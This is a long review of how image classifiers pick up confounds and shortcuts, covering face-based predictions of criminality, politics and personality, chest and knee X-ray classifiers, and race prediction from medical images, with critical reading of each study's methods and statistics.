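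To show how little such a score means, Bowyer and colleagues took 1,721 mugshots and 1,721 pictures from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of face photographs. A simple classifier given only the directions of the edges in each picture distinguished the two collections with 95.9% accuracy. They then ran it on 689 portraits from a third collection, FERET, which they expected to contain almost no convicted criminals. The classifier labelled 63% of the portraits as criminals.

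Testing on a third source takes little work, and Wu and Zhang nearly did it. They photographed ten students four times each and ran the photos through their classifiers. They reported that the labels were consistent more than 83% of the time, but didn't report how many of the students the classifiers labelled as criminals.

Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any paper of this kind in which the photographs for each label come from a different source. They suggest two more convincing designs. One would compare identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, and the other would compare people who look alike and appear in the same group photograph. They also describe a study in which human judges, shown photographs from a single source, did only slightly better than chance.

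They also argue more broadly that no such classifier could ever work. They imagine five photographs of one man: before he has thought of committing a crime, while he is planning it, after committing it, in prison, and after his release. To label these pictures, a developer must believe either that the man was born a criminal or that one of these events changed his face. What counts as a crime also varies with place and time. This is a good argument against a distinctive facial mark of criminality, but it doesn't show that convictions can't be predicted from faces, because faces reveal sex and approximate age, and conviction rates differ by both.

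### Political views from profile pictures

The confound is less complete in Kosinski (2021), *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, because the photographs of liberals and conservatives came from the same websites. The study used one profile picture from each of 1,085,795 Facebook or dating-site users in the United States, Canada and Britain. As in the study of sexual orientation, it trained a logistic regression on the output of a face-recognition network, this time to distinguish liberals from conservatives.

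The classifier predicted political orientation from faces with an AUROC of 0.72 for American dating-site users and 0.73 for Facebook users. Human judges in earlier studies had scored about 0.55, and a 100-question personality test scored 0.66.

Some of this success came from demographics, since older people, men and white people in the United States are more likely to be conservative. When Kosinski compared only pairs of the same gender and ethnicity whose ages were within a year of each other, the AUROC fell only to 0.69. Software had estimated these traits from the pictures, and its age estimates correlated at just 0.65 with the ages people gave. But the AUROC was 0.71 for a subset of the Facebook users when Kosinski used self-reported age and gender and a research assistant's ethnicity labels, so errors in the software are unlikely to explain the result. The broad ethnic categories are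 a more plausible explanation, because people labelled white differ in ancestry, which may be correlated with politics.

Kosinski also measured some aspects of presentation. Head position alone gave an AUROC of 0.58, facial expression 0.57, and glasses and facial hair 0.51 to 0.52. Together they reached 0.59, compared with 0.73 for the full classifier. Kosinski acknowledged that better measurements of more such features might account for the whole difference, so it can't safely be attributed to anatomy. He suggested using photographs taken in a standardised setting.

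Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, found that their network used men's shirt collars, a cue that wasn't on Kosinski's list. They trained it on photographs of about 3,300 Danish local election candidates, in greyscale because Danish parties of the left and right use red and blue. The collars had survived the usual cropping and showed up in a heatmap of the areas that influenced the network. Cropping more tightly reduced its accuracy for men from 65% to 61%. The candidates it rated as right-wing also tended to look happier.

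### The same question in a laboratory

Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023) ran the more controlled test in *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images*, published in *American Psychologist* in March 2024. They used portraits of 591 people, with an average age of 22, recruited at a private American university. The participants all wore the same kind of black T-shirt, took off their jewellery, shaved any facial hair, pulled back their hair, and cleaned their faces until a fresh wipe showed no trace of make-up. They sat upright at a fixed distance from a camera set at eye level, breathed out and relaxed their faces. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis chose the best picture of each person.

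The participants had also answered five questions that placed them on a scale from conservative to liberal. A regression was trained on everyone but one person, then predicted that person's position from the output of a face-recognition network, and this was repeated for each participant. The predictions correlated with the answers at r = 0.21, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. After Kosinski and colleagues removed the part of the political score that age, gender and ethnicity could predict, the correlation was 0.22. It was the same among just the 436 white participants.

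To compare these correlations with the online scores, we can convert between the two measures. For two groups of equal size whose scores follow bell curves of equal width,

r = d / √(d² + 4), where d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Here d is the gap between the groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In the table, the AUROCs for profile pictures and the correlations in the other rows are measured values, and the rest are conversions.

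| Basis for the prediction | Demographics controlled? | r | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profile pictures | No | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Profile pictures | Yes | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Laboratory portraits | No | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Laboratory portraits | Yes | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Size of lower face, white laboratory participants | Age and gender | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Politicians' portraits, laboratory-trained model | In training only | 0.13 | 0.57 |

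A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in political views. Kosinski and colleagues compare it to the correlation between job interviews and success at work, which is 0.20. A correlation of 0.22 is too weak to establish any one person's politics, but they argue that even crude predictions can matter when applied to millions of people.

The two studies differed in more than their photographs, so the fall from 0.33 to 0.22 does not measure how much presentation contributed online. The online classifier learned from hundreds of thousands of faces and the laboratory one from 590. The online study also left out centrists and people who didn't know their views, which makes the two sides easier to tell apart. Running the online classifier on the laboratory portraits, or retraining it on 590 profile pictures, would be a better comparison.

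Kosinski and colleagues also report that human raters did about as well as the algorithm, with a correlation of 0.21, but the evidence for this is thin. A single rating per portrait gave a correlation of 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. The 0.21 comes from averaging 11 ratings, which was possible for only 145 portraits, and it was the highest of the 15 results they list. With 13 ratings the correlation was again 0.02, though for only 59 portraits. Averaging 11 ratings can multiply a correlation by at most √11, or about 3.3, so we would expect 0.02 to rise to no more than 0.07. The true single-rater correlation could be higher than 0.02, but these data don't establish that people can do the task.

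The test on politicians is more informative. Kosinski and colleagues trained a model only on the white participants' laboratory portraits, then applied it to official photographs of 3,401 American, British and Canadian legislators. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.13 with whether a legislator's party was on the left or right, and it was also predictive among men and women separately. A quirk of the laboratory sample is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. However, politicians are an unusual group, because voters on the left and right may prefer candidates with different kinds of faces.

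### What the protocol leaves in the picture

The protocol removes make-up, beards, hairstyles, clothes and backgrounds as explanations. It also stops people from choosing their own picture, which removes many differences that no researcher would think to list. That makes it a much stronger test than adjusting for a few measured cues.

Some differences between faces remain in standardised photographs. Kosinski and colleagues found that body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height, didn't significantly predict politics, but they had it for only 274 people, and the margin of error allows a correlation as high as 0.18. The colour of the cheeks and eyes didn't predict politics either. They don't report a similar test of skin texture, such as acne or sun damage. Some grooming, such as eyebrow plucking, also remains after a face wipe, and the area around the eyes and eyebrows was among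 those that most affected the predictions. They classed ethnicity only as white or non-white, so differences of ancestry within each group remain too.

The size of the lower face was the only facial measurement clearly linked to politics, with liberals tending to have smaller lower faces (r = −0.14). Andrews and colleagues suggest head tilt as another explanation. Tilting the head forward makes the chin look smaller, as does raising the camera, and participants had only been told to keep their chins at a right angle to their bodies. Andrews and colleagues recommend using a bite bar, which holds the jaw in place.

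Kosinski and colleagues acknowledge that head position may have played some part, but think it was probably small. They averaged each portrait's data with those of its mirror image, and they note that head position correlated with politics at only 0.10 in the online pictures. Neither point fully answers the objection, because mirroring cancels a turn to the left or right but not a tilt up or down, and 0.10 is not much smaller than the 0.14 that needs explaining. However, Andrews and colleagues did not measure tilt or show that liberal students lean forward more. Three-dimensional scans, which Kosinski and colleagues also recommend, could resolve the question.

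Even a difference in the face itself need not be inborn. Kosinski and colleagues describe three possible routes. People may treat someone with a large jaw as dominant, and he may become more dominant as a result. Genes or upbringing may affect both face and politics. Or political and psychological differences may affect the face over time, through diet, drinking or habitual expressions. The study doesn't distinguish between these routes. It supports the claim that neutral portraits of young Americans contain a weak signal of their politics that probably doesn't come from make-up, hair or clothes. The AUROC of 0.72 for online photographs had suggested a much stronger connection, but all of it could have come from things other than the face itself.

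### Personality scores from LinkedIn

Recent work on personality has returned to pictures that people choose themselves. Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, applied an existing algorithm to LinkedIn photographs of about 96,000 business-school graduates. The algorithm estimates the "Big Five" personality traits, which include extraversion and conscientiousness. Its developers trained it on photographs from people who also completed a personality questionnaire, and its estimates correlated with the questionnaire answers at 0.14 to 0.36.

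Men in the top fifth for "desirable" estimated traits earned 8.4% more in their first job than men in the bottom fifth. For women, the gap was 11.8%. Controlling for attractiveness, race, age, school and features of the picture such as smiling, glasses and blur reduced the gaps to 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women. A data company had estimated the salaries from details such as employer, position and location.

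As Gizmodo pointed out, none of these graduates took a personality test. The results show that something in the photographs predicts estimated pay, but it could be the quality of the portrait or the cost of a haircut. Guenzel and colleagues leave the mechanism to other researchers. In the 2026 version of the paper, they add that people tend to work in occupations that value their estimated traits, and warn that employers' growing use of such tools raises concerns about discrimination.

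*Knowing You at First Glance* (2026) claims only that its classifier predicts "apparent" personality, the type a person seems to be at first sight, and describes the labels as noisy and subjective. A classifier could predict such impressions very well from faces even if they were wrong.

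## Disease and diet from X-rays: hospital, machine and date as hidden cues

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams trained neural networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. Like the studies of criminal faces, many took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a classifier to find out what it had learned.

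### Two sources, two labels

Their first dataset copied the design of the earlier work. The 408 COVID-19 images came from an online collection of figures from scientific papers and websites. The about 112,000 negative images came from a single hospital run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), so an image's source again predicted its label perfectly.

In the second dataset, the 96,270 negative images came from a single hospital and the 1,596 positive images from several, and the two collections covered different periods. The dataset still looked safer than the first, because all the images came from one region of Spain and the same research team had published both collections.

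A network trained on the first dataset did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of its performance on the Spanish images. A network trained on the Spanish images also did well on images from its own dataset and poorly on the first, so drawing both labels from one region had not prevented this drop in performance. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team audited hundreds of variants, so the result doesn't depend on a single training run.

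Such a drop could have causes other than confounds. Simpler networks generalised no better, though complex ones might be especially prone to learning confounds. The published figures might also show unusually clear cases, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained. A harder explanation to exclude is that unfamiliar machines and image processing made real signs of disease more difficult to recognise, so the drop alone doesn't show that confounds explain all of the lost performance.

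### Text markers and shoulders

More direct evidence came from the images themselves. DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps, also called attribution maps, which colour each pixel by its contribution to a prediction. Their method compares an X-ray x with a reference image x′, here an X-ray without COVID-19. For each pixel i, the contribution is

φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ]

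where f is the classifier's output and α sets the blend, from all reference (0) to all X-ray (1). E is the average over many references and blends. A pixel scores highly if it differs from the reference and the output is sensitive to it.

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also frequently highlighted laterality markers (letters or tokens that label the left or right side of the body), arrows, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't normally look in these places for COVID-19.

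The researchers then trained two generative networks, one to make negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. Each had to produce images that another network couldn't distinguish from real ones, and translating an image there and back had to restore the original. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as real disease and recovery would, but they often also added or removed text markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The COVID-19 classifiers reliably gave the altered images the new label. This test shows that the changes together could flip a prediction, but not how much of the effect came from the lungs and how much from the markers or borders.

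To isolate single cues, DeGrave and colleagues cut and pasted parts of the X-rays. In one pair of images, from a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative patient, they swapped the laterality markers. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative patient, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive patient, dividing the odds by about 280. As a negative control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive patient's score as much, and only four raised the negative patient's score more.

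They also tested posture. Shoulders tended to sit at the upper border of the positive images and slightly lower in the negative ones. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners multiplied the predicted odds by about 700, again a larger effect than all but four of 1,000 random patches. Pfungst could get Clever Hans to give wrong answers on demand, and these edits similarly show that someone can control the classifier's answer by controlling the cue. They don't show how much of the classifier's overall score depended on markers or posture.

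These cues depend heavily on who assembles the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) looks for specific shortcuts in COVID-19 collections. In COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, sharpness and contrast each helped distinguish positive from negative images. Three collections curated by medical professionals had neither shortcut, though they could contain others.

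### Pneumonia at three hospitals

The precedent for this work was a pneumonia study by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, which used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The label "pneumonia" applied to 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

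A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861. Their figures imply that Mount Sinai supplied about 92% of the pneumonia images in the test set and 20% of the others, so the AUROC formula for a yes/no cue gives ½ + ½(0.92 − 0.20) = 0.86.

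Recognizing the hospital can't help the network tell which patients within that hospital have pneumonia. The network still scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, so it had learned something besides the hospital. Its score in Indiana is consistent with that, but is imprecise because the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

To test whether networks use the hospital as a cue for pneumonia, the researchers built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two hospitals. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every dataset, and only the share of cases from each hospital varied.

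| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did on X-rays from Indiana. The improvement is clearer than the decline because the Indiana scores have wide margins of error. These results are better evidence that the network relied on a confound than a single failed test at another hospital would be, because the researchers manipulated the confound themselves.

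Removing the cue from the images would be difficult. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It made particular use of a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but cropping out the token would not have removed the cue. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

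Using data from only one hospital doesn't remove the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the stored emergency images had black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41%) than in the emergency department (33%), so recognising the machine would help a network predict the disease.

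### What testing at another hospital can miss

External validation means testing a model on data from institutions that contributed nothing to its training. It is good at exposing local confounds, such as one hospital's tokens, but can't expose a confound that every hospital shares.

Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest tube, so a classifier could learn to detect the tube and pass tests at hospitals all over the world. In an emergency department, it might then miss untreated patients, the ones the hospital most needs it to find.

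DeGrave and colleagues found possible shared confounds of this kind in their data. Networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from other hospitals, and the difference in posture between positive and negative patients appeared in both datasets. They concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their classifiers' performance. That is plausible, since half the performance had already been lost and posture probably contributed to the rest. But they didn't measure how much these shared cues added to the external score.

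### Beans and beer in the knee

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) tried to predict something an X-ray should not show. They trained ResNet18, a small standard image network, to tell from knee X-rays which patients avoided refried beans and which avoided beer. The AUROC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from a US research project on arthritis, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*.

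To find the cues, the researchers trained networks to predict other facts about the same images. ZME Science reports accuracies of 98.2% for the clinic and 98.7% for the patient's sex, and says the networks could also predict race and the maker of the machine. They could predict the year of the X-ray too. An earlier paper from the same group, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), found that patients' demographics and outcomes varied significantly between the clinics. If people near one clinic eat more refried beans, a network that recognises the clinic can partly predict who eats them.

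These results show which cues were available, but they don't establish which ones the bean and beer networks used. Hill and colleagues make this point in a passage quoted by Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. Their attempts at correction are more informative, because when they removed differences due to the machine's manufacturer or the clinic, the networks learned other patterns. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes the attempts as only marginally successful.

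We would expect this if the cues overlap. A clinic has its own machines, its own way of labelling and cropping images, and its own patients, and all of these may change over the years. Hiding the label leaves the contrast typical of the machine, which carries some of the same information. While the label was available, using the contrast as well would have done little to reduce the training error, so a cue that seemed unimportant in the original network can become important after the correction.

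Predicting people's answers about beer from knee X-rays is a negative control because researchers expect no direct signal. It is more demanding than the random labels that Wu and Zhang used, because real answers are still correlated with the clinic and the machine. If a team claims to have found a new sign of disease in these X-rays with an AUROC of 0.70, the beer result shows that the same kind of network and data can score higher on something no radiologist would look for in a knee.

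The control has a weakness, though, because diet may be related to real anatomy. Heavier and older people tend to have more worn knees, men's bones are larger than women's, and weight, age and sex may all be correlated with drinking beer. The network could then be predicting beer drinking from real features of the knee that beer didn't cause. Sex alone probably can't explain the result, because by the formula for a yes/no cue, an AUROC of 0.73 would require the share of men to be 46 percentage points higher among beer drinkers than among abstainers. But several such traits together might explain a good part of it. A cleaner control would compare drinkers and abstainers of the same age, sex and weight who had their X-rays at the same clinic, on the same machine and in the same year.

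Software that searches for confounds also needs negative controls. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 detection methods on artificial data with no shortcut, and three of them reported one every time. On real chest X-rays, six to eight of 13 methods flagged information about sex in the networks' activations. Without the three methods that gave false alarms, the count was three to five of ten.

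### Editing one finding at a time

Saliency maps can't settle which cue a network uses. Some maps barely change when researchers randomise the network's weights, as Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) note in *RoentMod*. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* points out that Hill's bean predictions also came with saliency maps. Cooke and colleagues instead made counterfactual inputs with an image generator, RoentMod. It adds noise to a real chest X-ray and then removes it, guided by a text prompt such as "right upper lobe mass". The result should be the same patient's X-ray with one new finding.

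They started with X-rays that showed no disease, added one finding to each, and recorded how four existing networks' predictions for the other findings changed. A network that recognises each disease by its own signs should change only its prediction for the added finding. All four also changed other predictions. For instance, adding fluid in the lungs (edema) changed the prediction for hernia. Ark+, the network that relied least on such shortcuts, still raised its predictions for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentile points when RoentMod added a lung mass. The networks had apparently learned that a patient with one abnormality is likely to have others.

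That conclusion depends on the edit adding nothing else. Radiologists who reviewed 800 of the images found 93% realistic, but they also saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images to which RoentMod was supposed to add only edema. For each of the other findings, they saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images. A network that raises its prediction for an enlarged heart may therefore be correct. The effect of added edema on the network's hernia prediction is better evidence of a shortcut, because the edits seldom introduced medically unrelated findings. Even so, Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that an edited image may contain subtle changes that human readers can't see. Regenerating each X-ray without requesting any finding would help measure the effect of the editing process, much as DeGrave's random patches did for cutting and pasting.

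Cooke and colleagues also trained a network on a mixture of real and edited images. It did better than a comparable network trained only on real images, including on five of six findings in external tests. But the edited images introduced a confound in the opposite direction. Each was meant to contain exactly one added finding, and the network trained on the mixture tended to underestimate other findings whenever one was present.

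An edit can also change a patient's apparent characteristics, such as race, which networks can recognise in an X-ray. Min, You and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation*. They used separate networks to estimate race and age from edited images, then compared the estimates with the patients' records.

| Images | Race, AUROC | Age, correlation |
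| --- | --- | --- |
| Real X-rays | 0.996 | 0.89 |
| Edited with RadEdit, an earlier program | 0.803 | 0.48 |
| Edited with Min and colleagues' program | 0.977 | 0.83 |
| The same program without regional limits | 0.962 | 0.82 |

If a diagnosis changes after an edit with RadEdit, the cause could be the added disease or the change in apparent age. Min and colleagues restrict their edits to where the disease normally appears in the chest. The last row shows that this restriction accounts for only a little of the improvement, perhaps because the program had learned from pairs of X-rays of the same patient at different times.

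Restricting an edit to one region guarantees that pixels outside it stay the same, but not that the program chose the right region. Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, therefore check both whether an edit makes the requested change and whether it leaves other findings and medical devices alone. Of 2,400 edits, 97.4% made the requested change and 93.5% passed every check. Checking only the requested finding would have missed a failure in about one edit in 25.

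Age and beam direction affect the whole X-ray, so edits that change them can't be confined to one region. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) specify which variables, such as age, sex, beam direction and fluid around the lungs, help determine the image. Their program infers what is particular to the patient once those variables are accounted for, changes one variable, and generates the image again with everything else fixed. When it changed only the beam direction, a separate classifier detected the new direction in 99.6% of the images but recovered the patient's original fluid status in 72.6%. Three rival methods scored between 71% and 76% on fluid status, so the classifier itself may have caused some of the errors.

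Imperfect image edits make false alarms likely. *AI alignment in medical imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical test of whether a network's diagnosis changes when a generator alters only the patient's apparent sex or race. On artificial benchmarks, the test flagged 96.1% of the biased networks but also 22.0% of the fair ones. If one network in ten were biased, about two-thirds of the networks it flagged would be fair.

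## Race from medical images: a signal that survived many ablations

Radiologists can't tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray, and many have assumed that race doesn't matter when reading one. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary neural networks to identify race from these images with very few errors. They then ran many tests to find out how the networks did it. They found evidence against several confounds but never identified the signal the networks used.

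### The label and the scores

The label was patients' self-reported race. Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social, political and legal construct, and note that there is more genetic variation within races than between them. A correct prediction therefore doesn't imply an inborn difference. The chest X-rays came from American hospitals, and in the United States race correlates with income, work and access to doctors. Any of these could affect a patient's body or the circumstances in which a hospital takes an X-ray.

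The three main collections, from Boston (MIMIC-CXR), Stanford (CheXpert) and Emory University in Atlanta, contained 680,201 X-rays of 208,991 patients. Each network scored every X-ray for three groups, Asian, Black and White, and each AUROC compares one group with everyone else. The AUROCs were 0.97 to 0.99 on held-out X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, and 0.91 to 0.98 on X-rays from the other two hospitals. Other networks distinguished Black from White patients with AUROCs of 0.96 on chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.90 at other hospitals), 0.91 on neck X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms.

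These networks' performance dropped far less between hospitals than that of the pneumonia and COVID-19 classifiers. A cue found at only one hospital, such as a metal token, therefore can't explain most of the result, though a confound that many American hospitals share still could. The scores conflict with an earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues, whose network reached only 0.66 on 1,296 chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how that team reused a network trained on other hospitals' data, but they couldn't check this because they had no access to the X-rays.

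### Rival explanations, one at a time

Black and White Americans differ on average in build, bone density and rates of some diseases, all of which can affect an X-ray. Gichoya and colleagues trained classifiers on patients' records without the images to see how much these differences could contribute to predicting race.

| Information given to the classifier | AUROC for race |
| --- | --- |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
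| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels, CheXpert | 0.52–0.57 |
| Disease labels, MIMIC-CXR | 0.54–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together, Emory | 0.64–0.65 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.97–0.99 |

The researchers also held the suspected confounds fixed. Among Emory patients of similar body-mass index, the image networks still scored 0.92 to 0.99. Their scores hardly changed among patients of the same sex or similar age. On MIMIC-CXR images in which radiologists had reported no disease, they scored 0.91 to 0.95. Bone is among the brightest parts of an X-ray, so the researchers capped the brightness of every pixel at 60% to hide bone density. Networks trained on the capped images scored 0.96 and 0.94 for Black patients, although the researchers acknowledge that some trace of bone may have remained.

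A network trained on a version of MIMIC-CXR with equal disease rates across races scored only 0.75, which fits the other results less well. The paper lists this score in a table but doesn't discuss it in the main text. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so the network may have had too little to learn from. But disease may also have contributed more than the other tests suggest, for instance through differences in severity that a yes/no label doesn't record.

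The abstract concludes that the networks' success is "not due to proxies". The discussion is more careful, and concedes that a combination of these and other features could be partly responsible. We can estimate how large that combination would have to be. Suppose each cue follows a bell curve of equal width in both groups, and the cues are independent of one another within each group. The number of cues with AUROC a needed to reach a combined AUROC of A is then

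n = (Φ⁻¹(A) / Φ⁻¹(a))²

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, as before. To reach 0.98 using cues worth 0.65 each, a network would need about 28 of them. But 0.65 is what age, sex, disease and build achieved together, so the network would need 27 more sets of cues, each as informative as that one and unrelated to the others. This makes it very unlikely that the recorded confounds explain the result. It leaves open two other possibilities, a strong cue that nobody thought to record and a very large number of weak ones. An X-ray has tens of thousands of pixels, so the second possibility is less far-fetched than it would be for a questionnaire.

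### What the ablations could find

Gichoya and colleagues next looked for the signal by removing parts of the images. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, contains many of the detailed figures. For some of the tests, the researchers divided each X-ray into a three-by-three grid of squares.

| What remained of the X-ray | Network trained on altered images? | AUROC for race |
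| --- | --- | --- |
| 160 × 160 pixels | Yes | 0.95–0.96 |
| 4 × 4 pixels | Yes | 0.63–0.66 |
| Eight of the nine squares | Yes | 0.90–0.91 |
| One square from the top row | Yes | 0.87–0.88 |
| One square from the bottom row | Yes | 0.60–0.75 |
| Everything except the lungs | No | 0.85–0.87 |
| Lungs only | No | 0.68–0.74 |

They also filtered the images by spatial frequency. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the opposite. Networks trained on low-pass images did well until the blurring became severe. Networks trained on high-pass images did well even when the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize the images as X-rays. Covering the regions highlighted by saliency maps lowered the scores, but not below 0.67.

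The middle column of the table affects what each test can establish. Training a network on altered images can show that the remaining part is enough to predict race, but not what the original network relied on, because the new network may have learned a replacement cue, as the knee X-ray networks did. Testing the original network on altered images avoids this problem, but that network was not trained on chest X-rays with the lungs cut out, so it may have done worse because the images were unfamiliar, not because they contained less information about race.

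Gichoya and colleagues conclude that information about race is spread across the whole image. The figures support this and rule out a text marker or token in one corner as the main cue. However, a property of the whole image, such as its contrast or the way software processed it, would also be present in every square. Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify the hospital, a confound, from most single regions of a chest X-ray. We would therefore expect the signal to survive the removal of any one region whether it came from a diffuse anatomical difference or from a diffuse difference in how hospitals make the images.

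The researchers also tested whether the signal came from how the images were made. The networks still did well when trained on images from a single type of machine or a single hospital site, which counts against the machine and the site as explanations. On CheXphoto, a collection of re-digitised X-rays from CheXpert, a network did worse than on the original files but better than chance. Gichoya and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the signal survives a change in image acquisition. The drop could equally be because part of the signal came from the original acquisition or because the new copies were of lower quality.

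### Age, sex and illness in heart ultrasound

A more direct way to test a confound is to vary it on purpose. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) did this in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, using 433,469 ultrasound videos of the heart from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles and 99,909 from Stanford. A network trained on the Stanford videos identified sex with an AUROC of 0.93 but race with only 0.71 to 0.74. On the Cedars-Sinai videos, it scored 0.63 to 0.71 for race. A network trained at Cedars-Sinai on the same view of the heart scored only 0.54 to 0.60 for race.

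Duffy and colleagues then built training sets in which sex or age correlated with race to varying degrees. For sex, these ranged from a set in which half of the White patients and half of the others were men to one in which all the White patients were men and all the others were women. The AUROC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85 depending on the strength of the confound, and with the strongest confound it approached the score for predicting sex or age. When they instead predicted sex or age with race as the confound, the scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.84.

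The test videos must have shared the confound, because a network that had learned only to recognise sex would score 0.5 for race on balanced videos. For such a network,

AUROC for race = ½ + (p₁ − p₂)(A − ½)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of men in the two racial groups and A is the network's AUROC for sex. With all-male and all-female groups, the AUROC for race equals A. In the original Cedars-Sinai data, however, 58.5% of the White patients and 54.1% of the Black patients were men. With A = 0.84, the formula gives only 0.515. This agrees with what happened when Duffy and colleagues matched the groups by sex, which lowered the score for White patients from 0.59 to 0.57. Sex was a confound in the real data, but a small one.

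Illness was probably more important. A classifier given only patients' diagnoses, such as heart failure and kidney disease, scored 0.62 for race, about as well as the network did from the videos. Duffy and colleagues conclude that race prediction in their data could be mostly due to confounds. This is convincing for heart ultrasound, because little of the network's performance is left to explain.

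They say they can't extend the conclusion to other kinds of image, and the comparison suggests it doesn't hold for chest X-rays. Ultrasound networks recognise sex well and should detect at least some heart disease. If sex, age and heart disease were enough to identify race, these networks should have identified it nearly as well as the X-ray networks did. The X-ray networks probably use something that heart ultrasound either lacks or shows much less clearly.

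### Pixel counts and machine settings

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether classifiers could predict race from shades of grey alone. They gave the classifiers only a count of the pixels at each of 255 brightness values in each X-ray. These counts contain no shapes or positions, but they still reflect build, because a larger body produces more pixels of some shades. Across 298,827 images from MIMIC-CXR and three American academic health centres, the best classifier distinguished Black patients from everyone else with an AUROC of 0.77.

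Part of that score probably comes from the source of the images. The same type of analysis gave 0.60 on MIMIC-CXR alone, 0.66 on the other collections combined, and no more than 0.73 on any single collection. The pooled score is higher than all of these, which suggests that the classifier learned to recognise where an image came from. By the study's counts, MIMIC-CXR supplied about 45% of the Black patients' images and 72% of the other patients' images, so ranking patients by source alone would give an AUROC of about 0.63.

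The scores within single collections are better evidence. Burns and colleagues also restricted one analysis to 5,718 X-rays of male inpatients aged 60 to 80, all taken on the same machine model at the same voltage and within a narrow range of exposure. The pixel counts still scored 0.64 to 0.69, so overall brightness carries some information about race even when the main settings are fixed.

Networks given the whole image did far better. They scored 0.99 both with and without controls for machine model, voltage and exposure. This is the strongest evidence that these factors don't explain the original finding. Burns and colleagues also say they don't know whether the earlier networks used pixel counts at all.

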